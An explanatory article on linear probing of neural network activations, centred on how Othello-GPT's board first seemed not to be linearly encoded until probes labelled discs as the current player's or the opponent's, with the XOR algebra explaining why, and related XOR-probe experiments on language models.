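# When a failed linear probe was asking for the wrong variable

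## What does a probe measure?

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds while it processes an input. A network learns its weights in training, so nobody can look up in its code where it stores a given fact. Researchers can instead record the numbers that the network computes between input and output. If they suspect that those numbers carry some fact about the input, such as the part of speech of a word or the position of the pieces on a game board, they train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the fact from the numbers. When the probe predicts well on new inputs, the numbers contain the fact in a form the probe can read.

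A probe that predicts badly is harder to interpret than one that predicts well. In several studies, researchers trained a linear probe, the simplest kind, got poor accuracy, and concluded that the network did not hold the fact in a simple form or had no general version of it. Other researchers later probed the same or similar networks for a slightly different fact and got high accuracy. Both results can be correct because of how a probe works.

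### Activations and the residual stream

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or the moves of a game. It turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. The vector at one layer and one position in the sequence is called an activation.

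Each layer has two parts. An attention module moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network with one hidden layer, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they receive and do not replace it. The running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update at layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

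$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The residual stream at layer $\ell$ equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added up to that point. Layer 2's output is still in the sum at layer 6 unless something in between has cancelled it. As Barez and colleagues point out, no operation in the residual stream singles out its individual coordinates. A feature can therefore lie along any direction, and a researcher who inspected the coordinates one by one could easily miss it, whereas a probe searches over all directions at once.

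### How a probe works

The researcher runs the network on many inputs without changing its weights, saves the activation $x$ at a chosen layer and position, and pairs each activation with the correct label. The probe trains on most of the pairs, and the researcher tests it on the rest. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, split their pairs 8 to 2. They were probing a small transformer trained on move lists from the board game Othello, and their label for each square was black, white or empty. Their linear probe has the form

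$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

The activation $x$ has 512 numbers here, and $W$ holds 512 weights for each of the three labels. Multiplying $W$ by $x$ gives each label a score, which is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. Many versions also add a constant to each score. The softmax turns the scores $s_k$ into probabilities, $p_k = e^{s_k} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$, and the label with the highest probability is the prediction. Training adjusts $W$ to raise the probability of the correct labels. If the target variable (the quantity the probe is trained to predict) is a number rather than a class, the probe doesn't use a softmax and training minimises the squared error.

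The difference between the scores for "black" and "white" is itself a weighted sum, so the boundary between the two predictions is flat, a plane in 512 dimensions. A linear probe succeeds when flat boundaries can separate the activations by label.

A nonlinear probe has at least one hidden layer. The version that Li and colleagues used is

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x))$$

Here $W_2x$ is a set of weighted sums, the ReLU function replaces the negative ones with zero, and $W_1$ takes weighted sums of the results. The ReLU step lets the probe's decision boundaries bend and lets the probe respond to combinations of features, such as whether two features agree, which no single weighted sum can do.

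*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the ideas behind probing to two 2015 studies of word vectors. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gave the linear probe its name and its usual formula. It compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because they take readings without changing the network. It also notes that training a linear softmax probe is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck at a false optimum. If a linear probe scores badly despite enough data and a competent training run, no better set of weights exists for those activations and labels.

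### Why researchers prefer a weak probe

A linear probe measures whether a layer holds information in a form that a weighted sum can use. Researchers do not want the strongest probe available because, as Alain and Bengio explain, no layer can add information about the input that the layer below it lacked. A probe of unlimited power would therefore do at least as well on the raw input as on any activation. When Alain and Bengio trained linear probes through ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first of its sixteen blocks to 31% after the last. The deeper layers hold no more information about the picture than the earlier ones, but a weighted sum can use more of it.

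A powerful probe makes it harder to tell what the network has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) write in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training examples can learn any task from them. In a board game, the list of moves determines the position, so a strong enough probe could in principle replay the game itself. Its success would then be no evidence that the network had worked out the position. Belinkov reports an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information an activation contains. That seems right, but this estimate doesn't measure how easily the information can be read.

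The other reason for using linear probes is that the transformer itself reads its activations through weighted sums, as a linear probe does. Attention modules and MLPs both begin by multiplying the residual stream by matrices, and one more matrix turns the final activation into the output scores. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) present a theorem that if a network reads a feature out through a linear map, the feature must sit in the same subspace of the activations whatever the context. To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some other runs the network happened to arrange the numbers in a circular pattern, and in exactly those runs the linear probe also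 succeeded.

The theorem covers features that a linear map reads out, but every layer of an ordinary transformer also contains an MLP. Leaving out constants, an MLP computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1h)$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Apart from the final softmax, this is the formula of the nonlinear probe. A later layer can therefore use a combination that a linear probe misses. The architecture is a good reason to expect linear encodings and look for them first, but it does not guarantee them.

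### The linear representation hypothesis

The success of linear probes and related methods encouraged a general claim, the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits the hypothesis's current popularity to a 2022 paper in which Elhage and colleagues held that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. In the strong form of the hypothesis, every feature is represented this way, and an activation is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. In the weak form, some features are represented this way.

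The strong form has counterexamples. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) reports that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Lee and colleagues object that no counterexample can refute the weak form, since its defenders can always reply that the feature was not one of the "some". They propose to state the hypothesis for one model, layer, feature and input distribution at a time, so that each claim can be tested and possibly refuted. Under their definition, the feature is linearly represented in that setting if $Wx + b$ predicts it within a fixed error tolerance for some $W$ and $b$.

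A variable is "linearly encoded" if a linear probe can recover it from the activations with high accuracy. This does not require a dedicated neuron or a single direction along which one could push an activation to change the variable. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that classes can be separable without any such consistent direction. For example, when the seven weekdays are represented as points spaced around a circle, they do not lie along one direction, but a straight line can separate any one of them from the other six, so a linear probe can still identify the day.

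A network can also store a feature linearly even when a linear probe can't read it accurately. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear storage and linear reading as separate parts of the hypothesis and finds a quantitative gap between what linear and nonlinear decoding can achieve. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, their directions have to overlap, so a weighted sum meant to read one feature also picks up some of the others.

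### Checks on a good score

A probe's accuracy means little unless we know what a trivial method would score. The simplest comparison is the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. In Li and colleagues' Othello data, a probe that answered "empty" for every square would be right 52.95% of the time.

A better comparison is the same probe on an untrained network, one that still has its random starting weights. Random layers scramble the input but preserve much of it. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network on images of handwritten digits, its random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. In the Othello case, linear probes on an untrained network got 27 to 29% of the squares wrong, against 47% for the constant guess. Only the improvement over the untrained network can count as evidence of something learned. (A related reference point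 is the floor, the score that simple features of the input already allow, which Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, computes for several published probes.)

Control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, so that a probe could solve the task only by memorising. They call the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task selectivity. On activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer raised accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real task but by 21.6 points on the control task. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build such a control for properties that do not belong to single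 words.

A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe found. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues gave every training example the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the network's activations. To show that the network uses the information, a researcher has to intervene by changing the activations during a run and checking whether the output changes as the supposed encoding predicts.

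These checks are now routine. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues set out standards that include control tasks, the least expressive probe that suffices, a causal test, and repetition across random seeds and data splits. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026), which is typical of recent practice, trains one linear probe per target on frozen activations, puts no speaker's recordings in both the training and test data, and repeats every probe with shuffled labels at every layer. Probes have also moved beyond research, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) includes linear probes among its baselines.

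### The step from a bad score to a missing encoding

These checks guard against reading too much into a high score, but not a low one. Early probing papers often treated a low score as evidence that the information was absent. Belinkov quotes a 2018 paper by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema: "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Li and colleagues were more careful. Their nonlinear probes worked, so they concluded only that any internal board "does not have a simple linear form". Barez and colleagues now list inferring "not encoded" from low probe accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing.

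Even the careful conclusion that the network has no linear encoding of the state does not follow from a failed linear probe alone. The probe is trained on labels that the experimenter wrote to describe the state. Belinkov lists this among the limits of probing, because the researcher has to choose the property in advance, usually one that seems relevant to the task, and that expectation can bias the conclusion. The same board, sentence or number can usually be described in more than one reasonable way, and each description gives different labels for the same activations. A low score means that no flat boundary separates the activations according to one set of labels. To conclude that the state has no linear encoding, one must also assume that probes trained on the other sets would have failed.

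## Why did Othello-GPT seem to lack a linear board, and what reversed that?

Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on Othello moves. Their linear probes could not recover the board from its activations when each square was labelled black, white or empty. In March 2023, Neel Nanda reported in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a linear probe could recover almost the whole board from the same network. Nanda's probes succeeded because they in effect predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white.

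### The rules of the game

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and black moves first. A move is legal only if it encloses at least one unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the same colour. The player then flips every enclosed disc to their own colour. A player with no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move. The player with more discs wins.

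One move can change discs far from where it is played. If a row has a black disc at the left end and white discs on the next six squares, placing a black disc at the right end flips all six. The same move may also flip discs along other lines, and a disc near the centre may change colour many times in a game. This makes the colours hard to work out from a list of moves. To find the colour of one disc after move 40, a person would probably replay the game from the start.

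Whether a square is occupied is much easier to work out. Discs never leave the board, so a square holds a disc if it is one of the four in the centre or if somebody has played there. Li and colleagues point out that occupancy is a linear function of the moves, while the full black/white/empty state generally isn't. They chose the three-way labels because distinguishing only empty squares from occupied ones would have been too easy a test for a probe.

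### What the network learned to do

Othello-GPT has 8 layers, each with 8 attention heads. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four centre squares are occupied from the start). Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move at every point in 20 million synthetic games, in which both sides made random legal moves. It never received the board, the rules or the layout of the squares. Each token began as a random vector, so nothing in the input marked B4 and C4 as neighbours.

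The training games followed no strategy, so the network could learn from them which moves were legal but not which were good. On games not used in training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Li and colleagues also trained a version on games between expert human players, of which they had about 140,000, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time.

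The network might have memorised its training games. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games from which they had removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree. The copy still had an error rate of 0.02%, so it cannot have been repeating sequences it had seen.

In *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, an account of the work for general readers in The Gradient, Kenneth Li compares the network to a crow outside a window. The crow hears two people call out their Othello moves but never sees the board, and one day it starts calling out legal moves of its own. It may have picked up patterns in the sequence, such as players naming corner squares late in the game, or it may be tracking the position. Researchers used probes to look for a board inside the network.

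### The probes for black, white and empty

Li and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear probes on the activations after each layer. The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes got wrong for the network trained on synthetic games and for an untrained one.

| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, trained | Nonlinear, untrained | Nonlinear, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
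| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

The linear probe's error never fell below 20%. Training the network lowered that error by 5 to 7 points, depending on the layer, which Li and colleagues called marginal. The nonlinear probe's error fell to 1.7% after layer 7, more than 24 points lower than on the untrained network. On the untrained network, the nonlinear probe's error was only one to three points lower than the linear probe's, so its hidden layer alone did not produce that success.

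An error of 20% sounds less bad than it is. After an average move about 34 of the 64 squares hold a disc, or 53%. A probe that recognised every empty square and tossed a coin for the colour of every disc would get half of that 53% wrong, an error of roughly 26.5%. The linear probe on the trained network did only a little better than this, so it was picking up very little about colour. (The same count shows that always answering "empty" is wrong about 53% of the time. Li and colleagues give 52.95% for this guess in their text but a 47% error in a footnote, and the footnote seems to have swapped error and accuracy.)

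Li and colleagues first concluded from the linear probe's failure only that any internal board lacked a simple linear form. By the end of the paper, after the nonlinear probe had succeeded, they made the stronger claim that the representation was apparently "nonlinear in an essential way". They had some evidence for this. When they used the nonlinear probe to edit the activations, the network's predictions changed to match the edited board, which suggested that the probe had found something the network used.

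### How Nanda found the other labels

Nanda saw two possible explanations. The network might store the board in a nonlinear form and use it in that form, or it might store simpler features linearly and the nonlinear probe might be computing the black-and-white board from them. He leaned towards the second because he expected networks in general to store features as directions, but he took the successful edits as moderate evidence for the first.

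Nanda later heard that Chris Olah, a researcher known for work on the internals of neural networks, and Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, had disagreed about the same point in a separate discussion. Olah had registered a prediction in advance that the probe was doing computation on top of an underlying linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the representation was genuinely nonlinear. Two well-informed people had expected opposite results from the same evidence, even though the relative labels look obvious in hindsight.

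Nanda started by comparing two versions of a game rather than trying new labels. He took the first 30 moves and made a second version by changing only the last move, which turned one square, C0 in his numbering, from a legal next move into an illegal one. He then ran the network on the second version and tested the neurons whose activations differed most between the two. He replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its value from the first version and measured how far the score for C0 recovered. Replacing neuron 1393 in layer 5 alone restored about 75% of the difference in that score.

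To find out what this neuron responded to, Nanda collected the 30 positions where it was most active, out of about 3,000 from 50 games. In some of them, D1 was white and E2, on the same diagonal as C0 and D1, was black. In others the colours were reversed. Within a game, the neuron tended to fire on every second move, but on odd moves in some games and even moves in others. He then swapped the colours on every second board before averaging, and found that D1 consistently held an opponent's disc and E2 a disc of the player to move. If C0 is empty, this arrangement makes it a legal move, because a new disc there would enclose the one on D1.

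That reading of the neuron is incomplete. When Nanda plotted its activity over many positions, nearly all the strong activations came with the pattern, but the neuron didn't activate strongly in many other positions that had it, so some further condition must matter. Still, the pattern was clear enough to suggest a general idea, which he wrote in his notes at the time: "Omg idea! Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based".

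In the quickest test, Nanda kept the labels black, white and empty, but trained one linear probe only on positions where black was to move and another only on positions where white was. "Black" always means "mine" in the first set and "yours" in the second, so the absolute and relative targets are equivalent within each set. Both probes reached near-perfect accuracy.

He then applied the black-to-move probe to positions with white to move. It worked fairly well once he swapped its black and white answers, though it was less accurate in the corners. The weight directions of the two probes were almost exact opposites. I think this is the most telling of his early results, because if the network had stored absolute colours, the probe would have worked without the swap.

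This also explains why a single probe trained on all moves failed. The direction that means "black" in half of the positions means "white" in the other half.

Nanda got his main results in about 20 hours and warned of likely errors in the finer details. He probed only the activations after layer 6. He also left out the first and last five moves of each game, where the network behaved oddly, so his probes had a somewhat easier task than those of Li and colleagues.

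### The comparison layer by layer

Later in the year, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) published a fuller study, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They used the weights that Li and colleagues had published and trained one linear probe per layer on all moves together, with the labels mine, yours and empty. Black counted as mine on odd moves, and white did on even moves. They had 3.5 million training games, though the probes converged after about 100,000 samples, and they tested on 1,000 held-out games. The paper reported a linear representation, although Wattenberg had previously expected a nonlinear one.

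The table gives the percentage of squares each probe got right. In the paper's notation, $x^0$ is the vector for the latest move before the first layer, and $x^1$ is the activation after layer 1.

| Activation | Linear, untrained network | Linear, black/white/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^0$ | 37 | 62.2 | – | 90.9 |
| $x^1$ | 35.1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
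| $x^2$ | 33.9 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| $x^3$ | 35.5 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| $x^4$ | 34.8 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99 |
| $x^5$ | 34.7 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| $x^6$ | 34.4 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| $x^7$ | 34.5 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

With the absolute target, the linear probe stays at about 75% accuracy at every depth in the network, or 16 wrong squares on an average board. With the relative target it reaches 99.6%, or about one wrong square per four boards. The linear probe for relative colours also beats the nonlinear probe for absolute colours in every row where both have a score. That would be surprising if the network stored absolute colours in some nonlinear form, since the linear probe is the weaker of the two. The result makes more sense if the nonlinear probe was reading the relative colours and converting them, as Nanda had guessed.

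The last column of the table seems to be shifted by one row. Its entry at $x^0$ is 90.9%, which is far too high for a point where the network has processed only the latest move. A three-class probe that is right on 90.9% of squares must tell empty squares from full ones at least that often, but in a separate test on the same activations, Nanda and colleagues could do so only 76.8% of the time. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and report 90.8% after layer 1, 94.8% after layer 2 and 99.5% after layer 8. Their eight figures match the column to within 0.1 points if its first entry belongs to layer 1. Moving the column down one layer does not change the conclusion, because the linear probe for relative colours still outperforms the nonlinear probe for absolute ones at every layer where both have a score.

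Some of the baselines also differ from those of Li and colleagues:

| Accuracy for black/white/empty | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, trained network | 77–80% | about 75% |
| Nonlinear probe, best layer | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear probe, untrained network | 71–73% | 34–37% (target not stated) |

The nonlinear scores agree well. The linear scores differ by a few points, which is harder to explain because both groups probed the same weights, but they may have trained their probes differently. The scores for the untrained network are a bigger problem. A probe that always answered "empty" would be right about 47% of the time, so a properly trained probe should not end up at 35%. The higher baseline from Li and colleagues is safer to use. Against that baseline, the relative target still gains more than 25 points, while the absolute target gains only a few.

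Nanda and colleagues give another baseline that uses no network. They guessed that each square was in its most common state for that move number across 60,000 training games, and this was right 61.8% of the time.

The same paper also shows that a linear probe can tell empty squares from full ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads have added their output and before the first MLP. The heads supply this information by copying the earlier moves into the current position. The directions they write for a played square point almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862 (−1 would be exactly opposite). So occupancy was linearly encoded from the first layer on, and the linear probes for black, white and empty had failed only on colour.

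Linear probes could also detect whether the latest move had flipped a given disc. Few discs flip on any one move, so Nanda and colleagues scored this probe by F1, which combines the share of predicted flips that are correct with the share of actual flips that the probe finds. The score at the best layer was 97.1 out of 100. Like the relative variable, this one can be defined without reference to black or white.

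### Attention heads that follow one player

Attention heads also provide evidence that the network treats discs as mine and yours. An attention head weights each earlier position in the sequence and takes information mainly from those with high weights. Nanda and colleagues found some heads that give weight only to moves by the player whose turn it is, and others that give weight only to the opponent's moves. In the first layer, heads 4 and 7 attend to the current player's moves, and heads 1, 3 and 8 attend to the opponent's.

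These heads switch between attending to odd and even moves at each step of the game. When black is to move, a "mine" head attends to black's earlier moves, and at the next step it attends to white's. A head that tracked a black-and-white board would probably attend to black's moves throughout. Nanda saw such striped patterns near the start of his project, before he looked at any neurons, but only later recognised them as the first hint.

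Hazineh and colleagues counted the heads of each kind in their own network. Together, the two kinds made up about 62% of the heads in layer 1, 75% in layer 2, over 99% in layers 3 and 4, and 87% in layers 5 and 6. They made up only about a quarter in the last two layers, where many heads attended mainly to the game's first move. These counts fit the probe scores, which rise through the early layers and flatten after about layer 5. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network has largely finished computing the board by then.

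The attention heads cannot produce the board by themselves, because they sort moves by who placed a disc, and the disc may have changed colour since. Another part of the model has to work out the flips. In one game Nanda examined, the MLP layers had a strong effect on the squares the opponent had just captured and little effect elsewhere. He thought it plausible that the MLPs detect captures and that attention gathers the results, but he did not test this.

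### What changed and what did not

Li and colleagues had said that the internal board had no simple linear form, but it has one. The reversal also overturned their stronger claim that the representation was essentially nonlinear.

Linear probes for black, white and empty still fail on Othello-GPT, and Nanda and colleagues got even lower scores with them than Li and colleagues had. Absolute colour is not linearly encoded in the network, but it was a mistake to conclude that the board as a whole isn't either. Knowing whose turn it is lets you convert a relative board into an absolute one, so both sets of labels describe the same position. Nanda and colleagues write that their results do not contradict the earlier paper, which is true of its data but understates the conflict with its conclusion.

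The success of a linear probe strengthened the original paper's main finding, that a network trained only to predict moves encodes the state of the board. In *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, an earlier report on the project by Hazineh and colleagues, Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang had worried that a two-layer probe might be expressive enough to produce the appearance of a board by itself. A linear probe is much less able to do that, although the relative labels raise another question, since whoever writes them has to know whose turn it is.

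Chiu and colleagues, who followed Nanda's lead, concluded that guessing the right representation is crucial to this kind of analysis. Nanda and colleagues treat their result as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. People watching Othello see black and white discs, so black and white seemed the natural labels. But the network predicts both players' moves, and the rules are the same for each. A position with black to move has the same legal moves as the position with all colours swapped and white to move. Labelling discs relative to the player to move lets the network use one rule for both cases. Nanda and colleagues admit that this is easy to see in hindsight.

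They add a thought experiment from Wattenberg to show that the natural choice may not always be so clear. Suppose that a network models the physical world, and that researchers find a neuron that is active when the network computes the gravitational force between two objects. The neuron's value is the square of the distance between them. The encoding would look nonlinear to a researcher who probed for distance, but linear to one who remembered that Newton's law contains the squared distance and probed for that instead.

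## How can relabelling a variable make it linearly readable?

The colour of an Othello disc follows from two other facts, whether it belongs to the player about to move and whose turn it is. A network can store both of these linearly and still leave colour out of a linear probe's reach. To see why, code each fact as +1 or −1:

- $m$ (ownership) is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent.
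- $p$ (turn parity) is +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is.
- $c$ (colour) is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one.

Then

$$c = m \cdot p$$

When black is to move, $p = 1$ and "mine" means black. When white is to move, $p = -1$ and multiplying by $p$ swaps the colours. Since each value squares to 1, $m = c \cdot p$ also holds, so any two of the three values determine the third. The algebra is symmetric between ownership and colour, so which one a linear probe can read depends on which one the network stores.

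### The four cases

Suppose the network stores ownership along a direction $v$ and parity along a direction $u$:

$$h = m\,v + p\,u + \text{noise}$$

This is a simplified activation for one occupied square (a real one also holds the other 63 squares and other information). The directions need not be perpendicular. As long as they are not parallel, a probe can find weights $w$ with $w \cdot v = 1$ and $w \cdot u = 0$, which give $w \cdot h = m + \text{noise}$. If the noise is small, the sign of this sum shows whose disc it is.

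For colour, there are four cases:

| To move | Owner | Colour | Activation without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black ($p=+1$) | Mine ($m=+1$) | Black ($c=+1$) | $v+u$ |
| Black ($p=+1$) | Yours ($m=-1$) | White ($c=-1$) | $-v+u$ |
| White ($p=-1$) | Mine ($m=+1$) | White ($c=-1$) | $v-u$ |
| White ($p=-1$) | Yours ($m=-1$) | Black ($c=+1$) | $-v-u$ |

The two black activations average to zero, and so do the two white ones, so a probe that looks for a direction in which black and white discs differ on average will find none.

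The same result holds for every weighted sum. Assume that $m$ and $p$ are independent, that each is +1 as often as −1, and that the noise is unrelated to both. For any $f = w \cdot h + k$, the covariance with colour is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(c,f) = (w\cdot v)\,E[m^2p] + (w\cdot u)\,E[mp^2] = (w\cdot v)\,E[p] + (w\cdot u)\,E[m] = 0$$

because $m^2 = p^2 = 1$ and both averages are zero. Every linear feature of the activation is uncorrelated with colour, even though ownership and parity together determine colour completely.

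No flat boundary can separate the black cases from the white ones either. Suppose a score $\alpha m + \beta p + k$ were positive for both black cases and negative for both white ones. The two black scores add up to $2k$, and so do the two white scores, so $k$ would have to be both positive and negative. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, in which the answer depends on whether two inputs agree. *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) credits Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert with observing that no linear classifier can solve it.

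A flat boundary can get three of the four cases right, for instance by answering "black" only when $m$ and $p$ are both +1. That would give the correct colour for 75% of discs, but ordinary probe training doesn't find this solution. When all the weights are zero, the slope of the training loss is proportional to the covariances above, so it is zero too. The loss is convex, so no other weights can do better. The trained probe therefore gives black and white equal probability for every disc. (The 75% solution loses because it can't be confident about the cases it gets right without being just as confident about the one it gets wrong.)

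### Splitting the game by turn, or adding a hidden layer

If we give the probe only positions with black to move, $p$ is always 1 and colour equals ownership. The activation becomes $c\,v + u$ plus noise, and a linear probe can read $c$ along $v$. With white to move, $m = -c$ and the activation becomes $-c\,v - u$ plus noise. Reading $c$ then requires the weights $-w$ instead of $w$.

This explains why Nanda's separate probes for the two players' turns pointed in nearly opposite directions. He called the full game "a pathological example for linear probes".

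Four hidden units are enough for a nonlinear probe to turn ownership and parity into colour, as Nanda guessed that the successful one did:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(m+p) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-m-p) - \mathrm{ReLU}(m-p) - \mathrm{ReLU}(p-m) = 2c$$

If $m$ and $p$ agree, one of the first two terms equals 2 and the rest are zero. If they disagree, one of the last two equals 2, and the minus sign makes the total −2. The probe's first layer can compute each sum inside the brackets because $m$ and $p$ are both linearly readable, and the second layer adds up the results. Recovering colour this way takes very little computation, so the nonlinear probe's success doesn't imply that the network itself had computed colour.

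### What a probe scores without seeing colour

The derivation predicts that a linear probe for black, white and empty should identify empty squares but do no better than chance at telling black from white. With discs on about 53% of the squares, that gives an accuracy of about 73.4%. Nanda and colleagues' failed linear probe scored between 74.4% and 75.0% from the first layer on. A probe that got the colour right three times out of four would have scored about 87%.

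The measured scores are still slightly above 73.4%, and there is a simple reason to expect that. The covariance formula is zero only if ownership and parity are both balanced, and in Othello ownership isn't. The player who has just moved has added a disc and flipped at least one, so "yours" is more common than "mine". Let $D$ be the opponent's lead in discs, seen from the player about to move. A move that flips $f$ discs changes the lead to

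$$D_{\text{new}} = 2f + 1 - D_{\text{old}}$$

Two successive leads therefore add up to $2f+1$, which is at least 3, so the average lead is at least 1.5 discs. A probe can use this by reading whose turn it is and giving every disc the colour of the player who has just moved. That adds at least 1.2 points, for a total of at least 74.6%. If the average move flips two discs, the total is 75.4%. These figures ignore passes, but they almost exactly match the result from Nanda and colleagues' probe.

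Other clues could raise the score further. The disc just played always belongs to the player who placed it, and some squares tend to hold one colour at a particular stage of the game. A corner disc can never change colour, because no line of discs can enclose it. Unless a player has passed, the number of the move that placed it therefore determines its colour. These clues may explain why Li and colleagues' linear probes reached 77 to 80%, though neither paper tests this.

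Mistakes about emptiness lower the score by at most about one point, since a linear probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. An untrained network preserves the list of moves less cleanly, so its score of 71 to 73% in Li and colleagues' tests is also about what we would expect from a probe that detects most of the empty squares but no colours.

### When colour would be linear too

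Colour would be linearly readable if the network had computed the product itself and stored it along a third direction $t$:

$$h = m\,v + p\,u + c\,t + \text{noise}$$

A probe could then read $c$ along $t$ without using $v$ or $u$. It could also read every other yes-or-no function of ownership and parity, since the four coefficients in $\alpha + \beta m + \gamma p + \delta mp$ can match any answers to the four cases.

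The product is cheap to compute. For inputs coded as 0 or 1, as Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, point out, a single neuron computes AND:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) = x_1 \wedge x_2$$

XOR equals $x_1 + x_2 - 2(x_1 \wedge x_2)$, so it is linear in the two inputs and their AND. One neuron per square computing that AND would be enough to make the colours on the whole board linearly readable, and each layer of Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons. Yet linear probes for colour fail after every layer. The network seems never to store the AND at a useful strength, and predicting legal moves does not require it.

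A network might also compute such products for no obvious reason. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested that language models do this in at least some settings. Sam Marks, another researcher, thought the idea was absurd, but the experiments he ran to refute it, described in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), supported it.

Marks used 3,000 statements about cities, half negated with "not", and put either "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. He ran them through the language model LLaMA-2-13B and trained linear probes on the activation at the final full stop, after layer 14. One probe had to detect an XOR, whether the statement either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. This XOR has no natural meaning and no evident use to the model, but the probe was still almost perfect on held-out statements. XOR probes also worked on random text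 followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

To test whether any large network would give this result, Marks shuffled the model's weights and repeated the experiment. "Alice" and "not" were still readable separately, but the probe for their XOR did no better than 75%, which a boundary can score by getting three of the four cases right, so the trained weights must contribute something. Marks thought it most likely, though he found the explanation unsatisfying, that the model computes many useful features that happen to correlate slightly with the XOR, and the probe adds them up.

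Commenters on the post offered other explanations. One, Hoagy, suggested that the model might encode one feature slightly differently when the other is present, for example because the same attention heads carry both. Any such systematic difference would let a probe recover the XOR. Fabien Roger passed artificial features through ten random layers and found that their XOR became readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature.

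Some replies reported failures. One commenter used a different model and combined "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Linear probes read each feature with over 90% accuracy but got no more than 75% on their XOR. In another test, on the much smaller model Pythia-70m, probes exceeded 75% on the XOR only in the last layer at one point in training.

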